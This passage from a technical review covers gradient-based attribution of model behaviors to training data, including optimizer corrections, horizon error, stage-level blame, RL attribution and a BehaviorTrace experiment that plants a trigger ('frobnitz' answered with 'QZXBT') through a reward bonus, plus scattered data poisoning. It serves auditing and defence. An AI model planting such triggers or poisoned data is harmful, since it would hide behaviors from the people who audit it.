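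Patterns across whole families of data did transfer. The arithmetic data came in four families. Worked examples showed each step in the same format as the test, verbal procedures described the steps in words, and code traces showed them in code. Primitive facts were single operations, such as 88 × 2 = 176. For each family, the team calculated how often its blocks appeared among the most helpful 5 percent and the most harmful 5 percent, relative to the family's share of the data. Chance would give a value of 1.

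The researchers then deleted whole families to see how much the model depended on them. Each run started from the checkpoint where the skill was appearing, removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, and trained on the rest for eight epochs. They repeated every deletion with three seeds and compared it with removing 3,200 blocks at random.

| Family | Frequency among most helpful blocks | Frequency among most harmful blocks | Problems solved after deletion (of 200) |
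|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | | | 148 |

The four arithmetic families rank in the same order in the helpful column as they do by how much damage deleting them causes. With four families, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24, so this is limited evidence. The harmful column also ranks them in this order, so these frequencies show which families the query is sensitive to but not whether a family helps or hurts overall.

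This could badly mislead an auditor. Worked examples were more than twice as common as expected by chance among the blocks whose removal should lower the loss, but someone who deleted all the worked examples to improve the model would have destroyed the skill. Similarly, if bad medical advice is common among the blocks ranked most responsible for a harmful response, the auditor should also check whether it is equally common at the other end of the ranking.

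The deletion results also have confounds. Worked examples share the test's format, so deleting them removed practice with the format as well as with arithmetic. Deleting 3,200 blocks removed an entire arithmetic family but only a quarter of the web text. Arithmetic made up 43 percent of the remaining data after deleting an arithmetic family, 50 percent after random deletion and 57 percent after deleting web text. These differences could explain why the model did better without some of its web text, and perhaps also the small losses from deleting code traces and verbal procedures. On the smaller model, only deleting worked examples had a statistically significant effect.

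Family patterns can also depend on whether the model has seen the data before. In windows on fully trained 86-million-parameter models, web text became more prominent among the helpful blocks and worked examples became less prominent. The models had already seen the arithmetic blocks in those windows but not the web blocks, which Lee and colleagues think explains the shift. An auditor who mixes replayed and new documents in one window could get the same artifact.

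### When the formula assumes the wrong optimizer

Deng and colleagues tested scores for individual examples by leaving one example out of a single update, finishing the run as before, and measuring the change in the final model. They divide the errors in the predictions into three kinds. Configuration error comes from a formula that doesn't match the training procedure. Algorithm error comes from approximations in the calculation, mainly the first-order one. System error comes from rounding and from hardware that doesn't always reproduce the same result, and it affects retraining too. System error was small in their experiments. The largest configuration error came from using the SGD formula on models trained with AdamW.

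Leaving out weight decay and a correction for the first few steps, AdamW works like this:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the batch, $m_t$ is the running average of gradients, and $v_t$ is the running average of their squares. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly old gradients fade from these averages, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ gives parameters with small gradients larger steps relative to their gradients.

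This division can reverse a ranking. Suppose document A has a gradient of 1 on a parameter where $\sqrt{v}$ is 2, and document B has a gradient of 0.1 on another parameter where $\sqrt{v}$ is 0.1. If the query is equally sensitive to both parameters, the SGD formula gives A ten times B's score. After AdamW's division, A's update is 0.5 and B's is 1, so B has twice the effect (ignoring the small changes that the documents make to $v$ itself).

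The running averages also delay an example's effect. With the common setting $\beta_1=0.9$, only a tenth of an example's gradient acts on the parameters in the first update, and it takes ten updates for about 65 percent to do so. The corrected formula therefore follows how the removal changes the parameters and both averages. If dots mark these changes, then at every step after the removal

$$\dot m_t=(1-\beta_1)H_t\dot\theta_t+\beta_1\dot m_{t-1},\qquad \dot v_t=2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\odot(H_t\dot\theta_t)+\beta_2\dot v_{t-1}$$

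where $\odot$ multiplies parameter by parameter. The Hessian turns a change in the parameters into a change in the next gradient, which enters both averages and then affects the parameters again. This calculation takes about three times as much memory and compute as the SGD version.

The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects before and after the correction. The first two models are small networks that classify handwritten digits.

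| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Fully connected network | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Convolutional network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
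| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction roughly doubled the correlation for both language models. When Deng and colleagues trained the digit classifiers with SGD instead, the SGD formula did better. For the fully connected network at a learning rate of 0.001, its correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.05 for the AdamW formula. The gain therefore comes from matching the formula to the optimizer.

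The Llama results are still poor, even though that run had only 64 updates (512 examples in batches of 8). Part of the reason may be that, to save memory, the calculation kept only 256 randomly chosen parameters at a time, out of more than a billion, and averaged the scores from ten such samples. It also estimated the curvature from gradients instead of computing it exactly. These shortcuts make it hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from the first-order approximation, and are one reason not to compare these correlations directly with the LDS values for exact derivatives.

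*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang et al., 2026) studied the same mismatch using Shapley values, which average an example's contribution over many possible subsets of the training data. The paper estimated these values by retraining one model design with SGD and again with Adam, and the correlation between the two sets was only 0.06. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, but it suggests that a document's value depends on the optimizer. SGD-based scores also had a correlation of only about 0.11 with true contributions under Adam. In a separate test on actual changes in validation loss, the SGD-based scores reached 0.74 and an Adam version exceeded 0.99. The Adam version takes the running averages as given at each update, so its result covers immediate effects but not delayed ones.

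### Why the error grows with the horizon

Even with the right optimizer, a first-order score gets worse as training continues. At each step the formula treats the gradient as a straight-line function of the parameters, which misses a term proportional to the square of the displacement. Later steps then carry this error forward along with the displacement. In one dimension, with displacement $d_t$ and error $e_t$, this becomes

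$$d_{t+1}=a\,d_t,\qquad e_{t+1}=a\,e_t+c\,d_t^2$$

where $a$ is the factor by which each step shrinks or enlarges a displacement, and $c$ grows with the learning rate and with how quickly the curvature changes. Relative to the predicted displacement, the error after $T$ steps is

$$\frac{e_T}{d_T}=\frac{c\,d_0}{a}\cdot\frac{a^T-1}{a-1}$$

Suppose the first step adds an error of 0.1 percent, so $c\,d_0=0.001$. If each step shrinks the displacement by 1 percent, the relative error never gets much above 10 percent. If each step enlarges it by 0.5 percent, the error is 13 percent after 100 steps, 34 percent after 200 and 126 percent after 400, which is larger than the predicted effect. The starting error is invented, but 0.5 percent per step is close to how fast the metagradient grew in the 86-million-parameter run. Such growth could explain why that run's scores became useless somewhere between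 100 and 400 steps.

Deng and colleagues found results that fit this account. They trained GPT-2 for three epochs on either 512 or 1,024 blocks of 256 tokens, in batches of 32, for a total of 48 or 96 updates. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the correlation fell from 0.67 in the shorter run to 0.33 in the longer one. At a tenth of that rate, it fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. On the digit classifiers, when very few training steps remained, the scores ranked examples within a batch almost perfectly whatever the learning rate, but they were less accurate for examples from earlier in the run.

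In *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, Liu and Li (2026) tested the first-order approximation on larger models over much shorter horizons. They continued training three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, swapped the gradient of one batch for that of another, and followed the effect for eight steps. For changes of up to a quarter of the full swap, the prediction error was below 10 percent and the predicted signs were typically right. For full swaps, the predicted sign of the largest effect was right in 65 of 72 cases, and the rank correlation for the size of that effect ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 across the models. Removing one document is a much smaller change than swapping a whole batch, so an auditor's predictions over eight steps should usually be more accurate than those for full swaps.

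On two small image classifiers, Liu and Li compared how well the full calculation and the exact effect after one step predicted the largest effect over 12 steps. The full calculation predicted it better, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.76 compared with 0.55 and 0.57, even though it only approximates the later effects.

One of these classifiers used ReLU units, which switch off when their input is negative. At first, halving the change to the gradient cut the prediction error to about a quarter, as expected for an error that depends on the square of the displacement. After 12 steps, halving the change only cut the error roughly in half. Some units had switched on in one run but not in the other, which a straight-line approximation can't capture. On such a network, testing with smaller removals might not make the predictions much more accurate in relative terms.

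Deng and colleagues also give a way to estimate the error without retraining. For parameter $i$ at step $t$, the error that a step adds is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\|\dot\theta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{v_{t,i}}}+\frac{[H_t\dot\theta_t]_i^2}{v_{t,i}}\right)$$

The first term comes from changes in curvature, and the second from the way AdamW's division responds to a changed gradient. Adding up these terms over the run gives an error proxy for each example. On both digit classifiers, at two learning rates each, the proxy's rank correlation with the actual error in the predicted parameter change was between 0.83 and 0.89 across 4,992 examples.

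The proxy could help an auditor decide which scores to check first, but it estimates error in the parameters, which may matter a lot or hardly at all for a particular query. It also grows with the square of the predicted displacement, so it will tend to flag the most influential documents even if their scores are fairly accurate in relative terms. The tested version adds up the errors without carrying them through later steps. This worked for runs of 78 updates, but it would miss the compounding of errors that makes scores unreliable in long runs.

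### Accurate about the window, silent about the final model

The high LDS values for 100-step windows are consistent with the theory of truncation, in which a window of that length can capture as little as 1 percent of a document's effect. The theory compares a windowed score with the derivative through the whole run. Lee and colleagues instead remove the data only from the window, stop retraining where the window ends, and evaluate the query on the model at that point. The score and the test leave out the same later steps, so truncation bias can't affect the LDS. The LDS mainly reflects the first-order error, which is small over short horizons.

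In the earlier truncation example, document A scored 100 over 100 steps and document B scored 9.95, but B's true score at convergence was 1,000. An auditor who reduced each document's weight and retrained for the same 100 steps would find that A mattered about ten times as much as B. A set of these tests could give an LDS of 1, even though B mattered far more to the converged model.

So a longer window brings the counterfactual closer to the one an auditor usually cares about, but it makes the first-order prediction less reliable. Deng and colleagues tested predictions about final models, but their complete training runs had only 48 to 96 updates, fewer than a single 100-step window. Neither study shows that scores from a short window in the middle of a long run can predict how removing that window's data would change the finished model. A window at the very end of training ends with the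 finished model, so its scores do apply to that model, but it gives no scores to earlier documents.

### The best horizon for choosing data

Developers who use attribution to select training data face a similar tradeoff. Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected digit classifier on the better-scoring half of each group of 64 candidate images, using look-ahead scores with horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps. The lowest test error came from 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001. Smaller updates cause less first-order error per step, so a longer horizon stays useful. Since 25 steps was the longest horizon tested, the best horizon at the lowest rate could be longer.

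Selecting data during training with these short horizons worked at least as well as scoring every example over a completed run and then retraining on the best ones. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the larger error of long-horizon scores. The finding that block rankings don't transfer between runs suggests another explanation. Scores from the completed run may not apply to the new run, while scores computed during training describe the model that is about to use the data.

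Very short windows can also make results worse. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learned a weight for every training example of a reward model, which scores chatbot responses by how much people would prefer them. They differentiated through segments that typically covered 5 to 10 percent of training, updated the weights after each segment, and repeated the whole run several times. Cutting the segments to one or a few steps made the results significantly worse. With the longer segments, the learned weights reduced the loss on science, mathematics and coding questions by about 15 percent compared with weighting all examples equally.

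These horizons are not recommendations for an audit. As with truncated hypergradients, good results after many rounds of selection don't show that the individual scores are accurate. A document's effect 5 to 25 steps after the model trains on it may also be largely unrelated to its effect on the released model.

### Simulating extra training from the finished model

The method in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) starts from the finished model rather than replaying part of training. It simulates a short run of $T$ further gradient descent steps twice, once with a training example's weight slightly increased and once with it slightly decreased, and stores the two resulting parameter changes. To score the example for any query, it runs the query through both altered models and compares the outputs, without computing any more gradients.

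This approximates the influence function, so it also ignores when a document appeared in training. If $g_q$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of the query and the training example at the finished model, the error from stopping after $T$ steps is

$$g_q^\top(I-\eta H_\lambda)^T H_\lambda^{-1}g_b$$

where $H_\lambda$ is the Hessian with damping $\lambda$. The error shrinks quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones, just as it does with truncated backpropagation at a minimum.

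Ma and Nyarko tested the method only on a digit classifier with 110,000 parameters. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 200 simulated steps and then leveled off. With the largest step size it later fell, perhaps because the simulation had moved too far from the finished model for the first-order approximation to hold. The LDS reached about 0.49, which matched or beat the established methods they compared. When they removed examples one at a time, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was about 0.02, so an auditor could learn almost nothing from the scores about the effect of deleting a single example. The other methods did no better.

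Answering queries with little compute also depends on extensive computation beforehand. Simulating 200 steps for each of the 5.9 million blocks used to train the 152-million-parameter model would take about 1.2 billion steps, compared with 91,553 in the original training run. Storing one full set of parameter changes per block would take about 3.6 petabytes. Ma and Nyarko intend the method for a limited number of sources, such as a publisher that wants payment whenever its articles influence an answer. An auditor could likewise run the simulations once for a few dozen suspect documents and then check them against thousands of harmful responses, but would first need another way to identify those documents.

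## Can a short window find a cause that lies outside it?

A short window gives no score to earlier data, such as the forum posts in the health chatbot's pretraining. A retraining test doesn't reveal this gap, because every model it compares starts from the same checkpoint, which the earlier data has already shaped. Scores from a fine-tuning window could therefore have an LDS of 1 without showing that the forum posts mattered.

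An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how much a short window can miss. They pretrained one 86-million-parameter model on web text and another on computer code; neither dataset contained arithmetic. They then gave both models the same 800 steps of training on arithmetic data. Afterwards, the model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the one pretrained on web text solved 26.

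They also scored a 25-step window in each arithmetic phase, and both windows passed retraining tests, with LDS values of 0.995 and 0.996. In both windows, worked examples were at least twice as common among the most helpful and the most harmful blocks as expected by chance. An auditor would have concluded that worked examples mattered most in both models and given nearly the same account of each, but could not have used the scores to explain why one model solved five times as many problems as the other.

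Deleting whole families of arithmetic data wouldn't have revealed the cause either. For this test, Lee and colleagues trained each model for 600 steps from a checkpoint saved before its accuracy rose. The table gives the number of problems solved, averaged over two seeds.

| Data deleted from the arithmetic phase | Pretrained on web text | Pretrained on code |
|---|---|---|
| Random blocks | 129.5 | 160.5 |
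| Worked examples | 0 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 113 | 153.5 |
| Code traces | 135 | 160 |
| Verbal procedures | 140.5 | 170.5 |

Deleting the code traces did no more damage than deleting random blocks, even in the model pretrained on code. An auditor could reasonably have concluded that code had little to do with the skill, although pretraining on code distinguished the better model. In these runs the gap between the models was 31 problems instead of 104, which fits Lee and colleagues' view that pretraining changed how quickly the models learned arithmetic.

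### Carrying an effect from one stage to the next

To score earlier data, an auditor has to account for how all the later stages of training change its effect. Unrolling only the last epoch can't do this. Bae and colleagues designed SOURCE to do it using a few checkpoints. SOURCE divides the run into segments, such as pretraining and fine-tuning, and treats the average gradient, average curvature and learning rate as constant within each one.

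These averages replace the long product of factors with a short formula. Multiplying by $(I-\eta\bar H)$ at each of $K$ steps is roughly the same as multiplying once by the matrix exponential $e^{-\eta K\bar H}$, where $\bar H$ is the average Hessian. For a document that the model saw in the first of two stages, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N_1}\,\nabla q(\theta_T)^\top\, e^{-\eta_2K_2\bar H_2}\,\left(I-e^{-\eta_1K_1\bar H_1}\right)\bar H_1^{-1}\,\bar g_1$$

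The subscripts mark the stage, $N_1$ is the number of examples in the first stage, and $\bar g_1$ is the document's average gradient during that stage. The first-stage terms give the displacement the document had caused by the end of that stage, and the remaining exponential gives the share of it that is left after the second stage.

Suppose pretraining takes 10,000 steps and fine-tuning takes 1,000, both with a learning rate of 0.1. Along a flat direction with curvature 0.001, a document's gradient produces a response of 632 by the end of pretraining (leaving out the factor $1/N_1$), and 572 of that, or 90 percent, remains after fine-tuning. Along a steep direction with curvature 1, the response is only 1, and fine-tuning erases it. The forum posts would therefore get a substantial score if they pushed the chatbot along flat directions that matter to the query.

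SOURCE doesn't require the order of the data, because it averages over all the positions a document could have had within its segment. Its score therefore describes an average over possible runs rather than the run that produced the model under audit. SOURCE also replaces the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative curvature, so a displacement in the formula can shrink or persist but never grow. As a result, it could underestimate the influence of early documents that slightly encouraged a behavior that later training strengthened.

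Bae and colleagues tested the two-stage version on two image datasets. For RotatedMNIST, which contains handwritten digits at five angles, they trained a classifier on four angles and then on the fifth. They took queries from the fifth angle and predicted how removing images from the first stage would change the final model. They ran a similar test on PACS, a collection of pictures in several visual styles. On both datasets, SOURCE predicted the retraining results better than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn did. SOURCE scores from a single training run were typically more accurate than the other methods' scores averaged over ten runs.

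Bae and colleagues had to pool the data from both stages for influence functions and TRAK, which explains part of the gap. But they also removed each method's highest-ranked images from RotatedMNIST and retrained, and removing SOURCE's top-ranked images changed more of the model's predictions than removing the other methods' did.

There is much less evidence for language models. Quirke and colleagues tested SOURCE on GPT-2, where it did much worse than the exact derivative, but their test had only one stage. Lee and colleagues tried to run SOURCE on their arithmetic models, but the calculation exceeded their 24-hour limit while still preparing the first segment. Neither attempt shows whether SOURCE can link a language model's behavior after fine-tuning to its pretraining data.

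### Assigning blame to a whole stage

An auditor may only need to know which training stage to investigate. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a model's behavior would have differed if training had skipped all the updates in one stage. The method takes the change that each update made to the parameters and momentum, carries it to the end of training with a version of the unrolled formula, and adds up the results across the stage. The sum doesn't depend on the query, so an auditor can compute it once and reuse it for many harmful responses.

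To check the estimates, they trained models in three stages, then retrained them with each stage skipped in turn. For each stage, they calculated the correlation between predicted and actual effects across test examples. The correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 for a language model that classified online comments as toxic or not, from 0.74 to 0.98 for chest X-rays, and from 0.55 to 0.84 for photographs of celebrities. A stage-level version of the method Wang and colleagues used to follow influence through training did worse in eight of these nine comparisons.

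Each correlation covers a single stage, so it shows whether the method correctly identifies the test examples that stage affected most, but not whether it compares stages correctly. The fine-tuning estimates could all be ten times too large without changing any of the correlations, and an auditor would then blame fine-tuning for something that pretraining did.

Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison within one training run. The comment classifier had learned to rely on words for race, gender and religion, which often appear in toxic comments. They divided its training into ten stages and scored each one for its effect on predicting whether a comment contained such words. For this classifier, the results of retraining agreed with the scores. Retraining without the three stages with the highest positive scores made the model less likely to predict this feature, and retraining without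 the two with negative scores made it more likely.

They also prove a bound on the error of a stage's score:

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\tfrac12\,C\,D^2\,e^{2\eta\Lambda(T-s)}$$

Here $D$ is the total size of the stage's changes, $T-s$ is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, $\Lambda$ measures how fast displacements can grow, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the loss and the query. If displacements can grow by about 0.5 percent per step, the exponential factor is 2.7 with 100 steps left and about 22,000 with 1,000 steps left. Pretraining is the worst case, because it comes first and usually moves the parameters furthest.

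Skipping all of pretraining is also an odd counterfactual. Without pretraining, the chatbot could hardly write a sentence, so pretraining would be responsible for nearly everything the chatbot does. To say anything useful about the forum posts, the auditor would have to define a much smaller stage, such as the batches that contained them.

An auditor also cannot treat the effects of training stages as shares that add up to the whole. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a model pretrained on code and then trained on arithmetic solved 130 of 200 problems. A model trained only on code solved none, and one pretrained on web text instead of code before the arithmetic phase solved 104 fewer. The two effects, 130 and 104, add up to 234 because the model needed the arithmetic data and also learned much faster from it after pretraining on code.

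Harmful data is even harder to trace when it is spread thinly across training. Zhang and colleagues added poisoned images to an image classifier's training data, either concentrated in a few batches or scattered evenly across all of them. Their scores separated the poisoned batches less clearly when the poison was scattered, because every batch then contained a similar mixture. Similarly, if a thousand documents with the same bad advice were spread evenly through pretraining, no stage of training would stand out.

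### When the model generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, early data also influences the final model indirectly, because each update affects the responses that the chatbot later writes and trains on. Asking what would have happened without one response can therefore mean two things, which *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) calls replay and intervention. Both remove the response's update, but replay repeats the rest of training on the recorded data, while intervention lets the altered model generate new data from then on. The two are equivalent on a fixed dataset but can give opposite answers in reinforcement learning.

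Suppose that in the first round of training, the health chatbot tells a user to stop taking a medicine, and a penalty makes such advice less likely. If the advice appears again in the second round, a second penalty nearly eliminates it. The numbers below are invented.

| | Chance that the advice appears in round 2 | Final rate if it appears | Final rate if it doesn't | Expected final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
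| With the first penalty | 20% | 4% | 18% | 15.2% |
| Without the first penalty | 60% | 5% | 20% | 11.0% |

Whatever happens in round 2, a replay without the first penalty gives a higher rate of bad advice, by 1.8 percentage points on average, so the penalty looks slightly protective. But the first penalty also made the chatbot less likely to repeat the advice and receive the second, more effective penalty. If the chatbot could generate new data without the first penalty, the expected final rate would be 4.2 points lower.

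The difference between the two answers is the effect of the changed data. For a small change in the weight of one response, Rege shows that

$$\text{intervention effect}=\text{expected replay effect}+\sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F(c)$$

where $c$ runs over all the ways that later data could turn out, $F(c)$ is the final value of the query in each case, and $\dot Q(c)$ is the rate at which the case becomes more or less likely. In the example, which removes the penalty completely, the corresponding terms are +1.8 and −6.0. Rege proves that such reversals can occur even in a two-round task where a learner chooses between two options with unknown rewards.

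More thorough replays can't close this gap in general. Rege proves that two environments can have the same probability for every possible continuation, and the same replay result for each one, yet have different intervention effects. Neither the probabilities nor the replay results capture how the environment reacts to a changed model.

An auditor can calculate the intervention effect if the model influences later data only through its own actions. Chatbot training on a fixed list of prompts with a fixed reward model roughly meets this condition. The auditor can weight each recorded continuation by how much more or less likely the altered chatbot would have been to produce it. But this requires averaging over many continuations from the same point in training, and a developer normally has only one. If users change what they ask in response to the chatbot's behavior, the calculation isn't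 valid in general, even with unlimited recordings.

In the two-option task, replay approximates intervention well at low enough learning rates, provided the learner keeps trying both options. The gap between replay and intervention shrinks with the square of the learning rate, while the effect of an update shrinks only in proportion to it. Rege doesn't measure how low the rate would have to be for a language model.

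Rege also precisely defines a limited horizon in this setting. The later data may respond to the change for $L$ rounds and then follows its original probabilities, but the parameter displacement continues to the end of training. The error is the sum of the contributions from the omitted rounds. A window that stops measuring after $L$ rounds leaves out more, because it also drops the later updates.

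### Scores for one round and for several

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the feedback problem by scoring one round at a time. They use PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that, in each round, collects a batch of experience, updates the model on it for several steps, and then discards the batch. The data is fixed within a round, so they can score each record with gradient dot products, much as TracIn does. The query is either the probability of a particular action or an estimate of how much reward the model will earn.

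The scores helped improve training. In a simple navigation game, the most harmful records tended to be those where the algorithm had badly misjudged whether an action was better than average. Across six tasks, removing harmful records in every round let agents match the best performance of ordinary training in 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds. When the team trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic, the same filtering removed about half the data and cut total running time by about three quarters.

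Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. A score from one round also can't explain a behavior that formed many rounds earlier. They tracked a simulated driver as it learned to slow down behind other cars. The scores showed sensible patterns while the habit was forming, but once learning had nearly finished, most were close to zero and dominated by noise. An auditor who applied the method to the last round before release could get a ranking that is mostly noise.

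Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow a record's effect across several rounds. If $\Delta_t^{(j)}$ is the displacement after update $j$ of round $t$, then in every round after the one that contained the record

$$\Delta_t^{(j)}=A_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(j-1)}+B_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(0)}$$

$A$ is the usual factor that carries a displacement through one update. $B$ accounts for the changed data, and it multiplies the displacement at the start of the round because the model collects new experience then. Setting $B$ to zero gives a simpler version that treats the recorded data as fixed.

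In a game about landing a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues found records that looked harmful over a short horizon but helped in the long run. They then tested the attribution scores on two simulated walking tasks by removing groups of records and retraining for two rounds. In the second round, the altered model collected its own data.

| Method | LDS, four-legged walker | LDS, two-legged runner |
|---|---|---|
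| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, data held fixed | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, with changes in the data | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Following the effect into the next round helped, but an LDS of about 0.2 is far too low to identify particular records as the cause. Including changes in the data made almost no difference. That is encouraging for replay, but the result covers only one round of newly collected data.

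Their theory allows larger effects over longer periods. It assumes that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the record, and it bounds the effect of changed data over $H$ rounds by $e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha}-1$ times an upper limit on the ordinary effect. The constant $\alpha$ depends on the learning rate and on how sensitive the data is to the model. With $\alpha=0.1$, the bound is 30 percent of that limit after 5 rounds and 120 percent after 1,000.

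Liu and colleagues also used the fixed-data version to filter experience in windows of at most five rounds. This filter needed 42.8 percent fewer rounds of new experience on average to match ordinary training, and it used less data than Hu and colleagues' one-round filter on all six tasks. But every window requires a second round of training, and on two tasks the filter was slower than ordinary training. They kept the windows short because, over longer ones, the recorded data no longer matches what the retrained model would have collected. An auditor looking for a cause hundreds of rounds back would face a much larger mismatch of the same kind.

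### A planted behavior with a known cause

Better training doesn't prove that a method can find the cause of a particular behavior. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests for this ability with BehaviorTrace, a set of experiments in which the cause is known in advance. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the planted behavior was to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word "QZXBT".

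The model first trained on ten examples of this pairing for 200 steps, to give reinforcement learning an initial behavior to strengthen. It then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, an algorithm that generates several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a randomly chosen half of the responses were eligible for a bonus, which they received if they contained QZXBT. The responses that received the bonus are the known cause, so a good attribution method should identify them.

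To confirm that these responses mattered, Nautiyal used retraining results from an earlier, very similar setup in which the bonus was available throughout training. Removing the boosted responses lowered the share of test prompts that produced QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect on any seed.

Without any boosted responses, though, the model on the first seed still produced QZXBT on about 65 percent of the test prompts. Nautiyal attributes this remainder to the ten warm-up examples. Even perfect attribution of the reinforcement learning data would have missed the source of most of the behavior on that seed, because that source was in the previous stage.

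In the main experiment, each method selected as many responses as there were true causes. The table shows the fraction of each method's selections that were correct.

| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
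| Late window | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The late window, which Nautiyal modeled on Hu and colleagues' method, found none of the causes because it contained none. This isn't a fair test of their method, which they designed to explain recent changes. But an auditor with only the last part of a training log would have the same problem, and would still get a ranking of examples even if none of them caused the behavior.

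The other methods scored more than four times the level of chance, but ranking the training steps by gradient size, without using the behavior, did slightly better than every targeted method on two of the three seeds.

This happens because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses all receive a reward of 0, the group contributes no gradient because the rewards don't differ. If one of them receives a bonus of 8, the adjusted rewards become about 1.7 for that response and −0.6 for each of the others, so the group contributes to the update. The planted bonus created reward differences within groups, and large gradients indicated such differences regardless of what the responses were about.

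So the methods had only found the steps in which the model learned something. When Nautiyal compared responses within the early steps that had any gradient, every method did about as well as random guessing. They could hardly have done better, because the test used one combined gradient per step, which gave all the responses in a step the same score.

A second test used a separate gradient for each response. The training logs contained no text, so Nautiyal generated new responses from a checkpoint at step 100 and checked whether the scores ranked responses with QZXBT above others in the same group. This tests whether a method detects the behavior, which is easier than identifying its cause. Results are reported as AUC, the probability that a response with QZXBT ranks above one without it, where 0.5 is chance.

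The average log-probability per token of a response, a simple measure of fluency, did at least as well as any gradient method in the same sample. By step 100, between 82 and 93 percent of responses contained QZXBT, so responses without it were unusual for the model and had a lower probability. Any score that favored typical responses would therefore have seemed to detect the planted behavior.

After a correction for fluency, the results depended on the seed.

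| Seed | AUC from gradient direction | AUC from gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Gradient direction was better than chance on seeds 1 and 2, and gradient size was better than chance on seeds 0 and 2. Before the experiment, Nautiyal required direction to clearly beat both chance and size, and no seed met that standard. With a new sample of responses from the same seed 1 checkpoint, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance, so an auditor who tested only the first sample would have reported a success.

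The behavior also varied among the three final models, which produced QZXBT on 100, 40 and 70 percent of the test prompts despite being trained with identical settings. A developer who retrained once without some suspect data and saw the rate fall from 70 to 40 percent couldn't tell whether removing the data or changing the seed caused the drop.

Nautiyal did find one consistent signal in the gradients of the QZXBT tokens, although the rest of the text obscured it in whole-response gradients. The token gradients had cosine similarities of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 with a query built from places where the model had actually written QZXBT. When the query instead placed QZXBT artificially at the start of a reply, the similarities were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. An auditor should therefore build the query from real harmful responses, because a query built from invented ones may point in the wrong direction.

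The tests covered only one small model. They also included no unrolled methods, such as RL-IF, which carry a response's effect through later updates and might do better. The planted behavior was also unusually easy to spot. Searching the logs for QZXBT and checking the rewards would have found nearly all the boosted responses without gradients, but an auditor can't search this way for a behavior such as flattery, which has no fixed wording.

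## What has gradient attribution found about the origins of harmful behaviors?

Researchers have also applied attribution to more realistic problems than a nonsense word, such as dangerous advice, compliance with harmful requests, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These studies test three abilities. Recognition is picking out training data that looks harmful or resembles the harmful response. Removal is finding data whose deletion makes the behavior rarer after retraining. Explanation is working out why training on that data produced the behavior.

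Success at one doesn't imply success at the others. In the health chatbot's fine-tuning data, a document that tells patients to stop taking their medicine is easy to recognize, but deleting it may change nothing if hundreds of others give the same advice. If deleting a thousand documents does make the chatbot safer, the auditor may still not know what those documents had in common.

The gradient scores in these studies come from a single checkpoint, an average over several checkpoints, or influence functions, which assume that training has converged. None of the studies unrolled a training run.

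### Recognizing planted data

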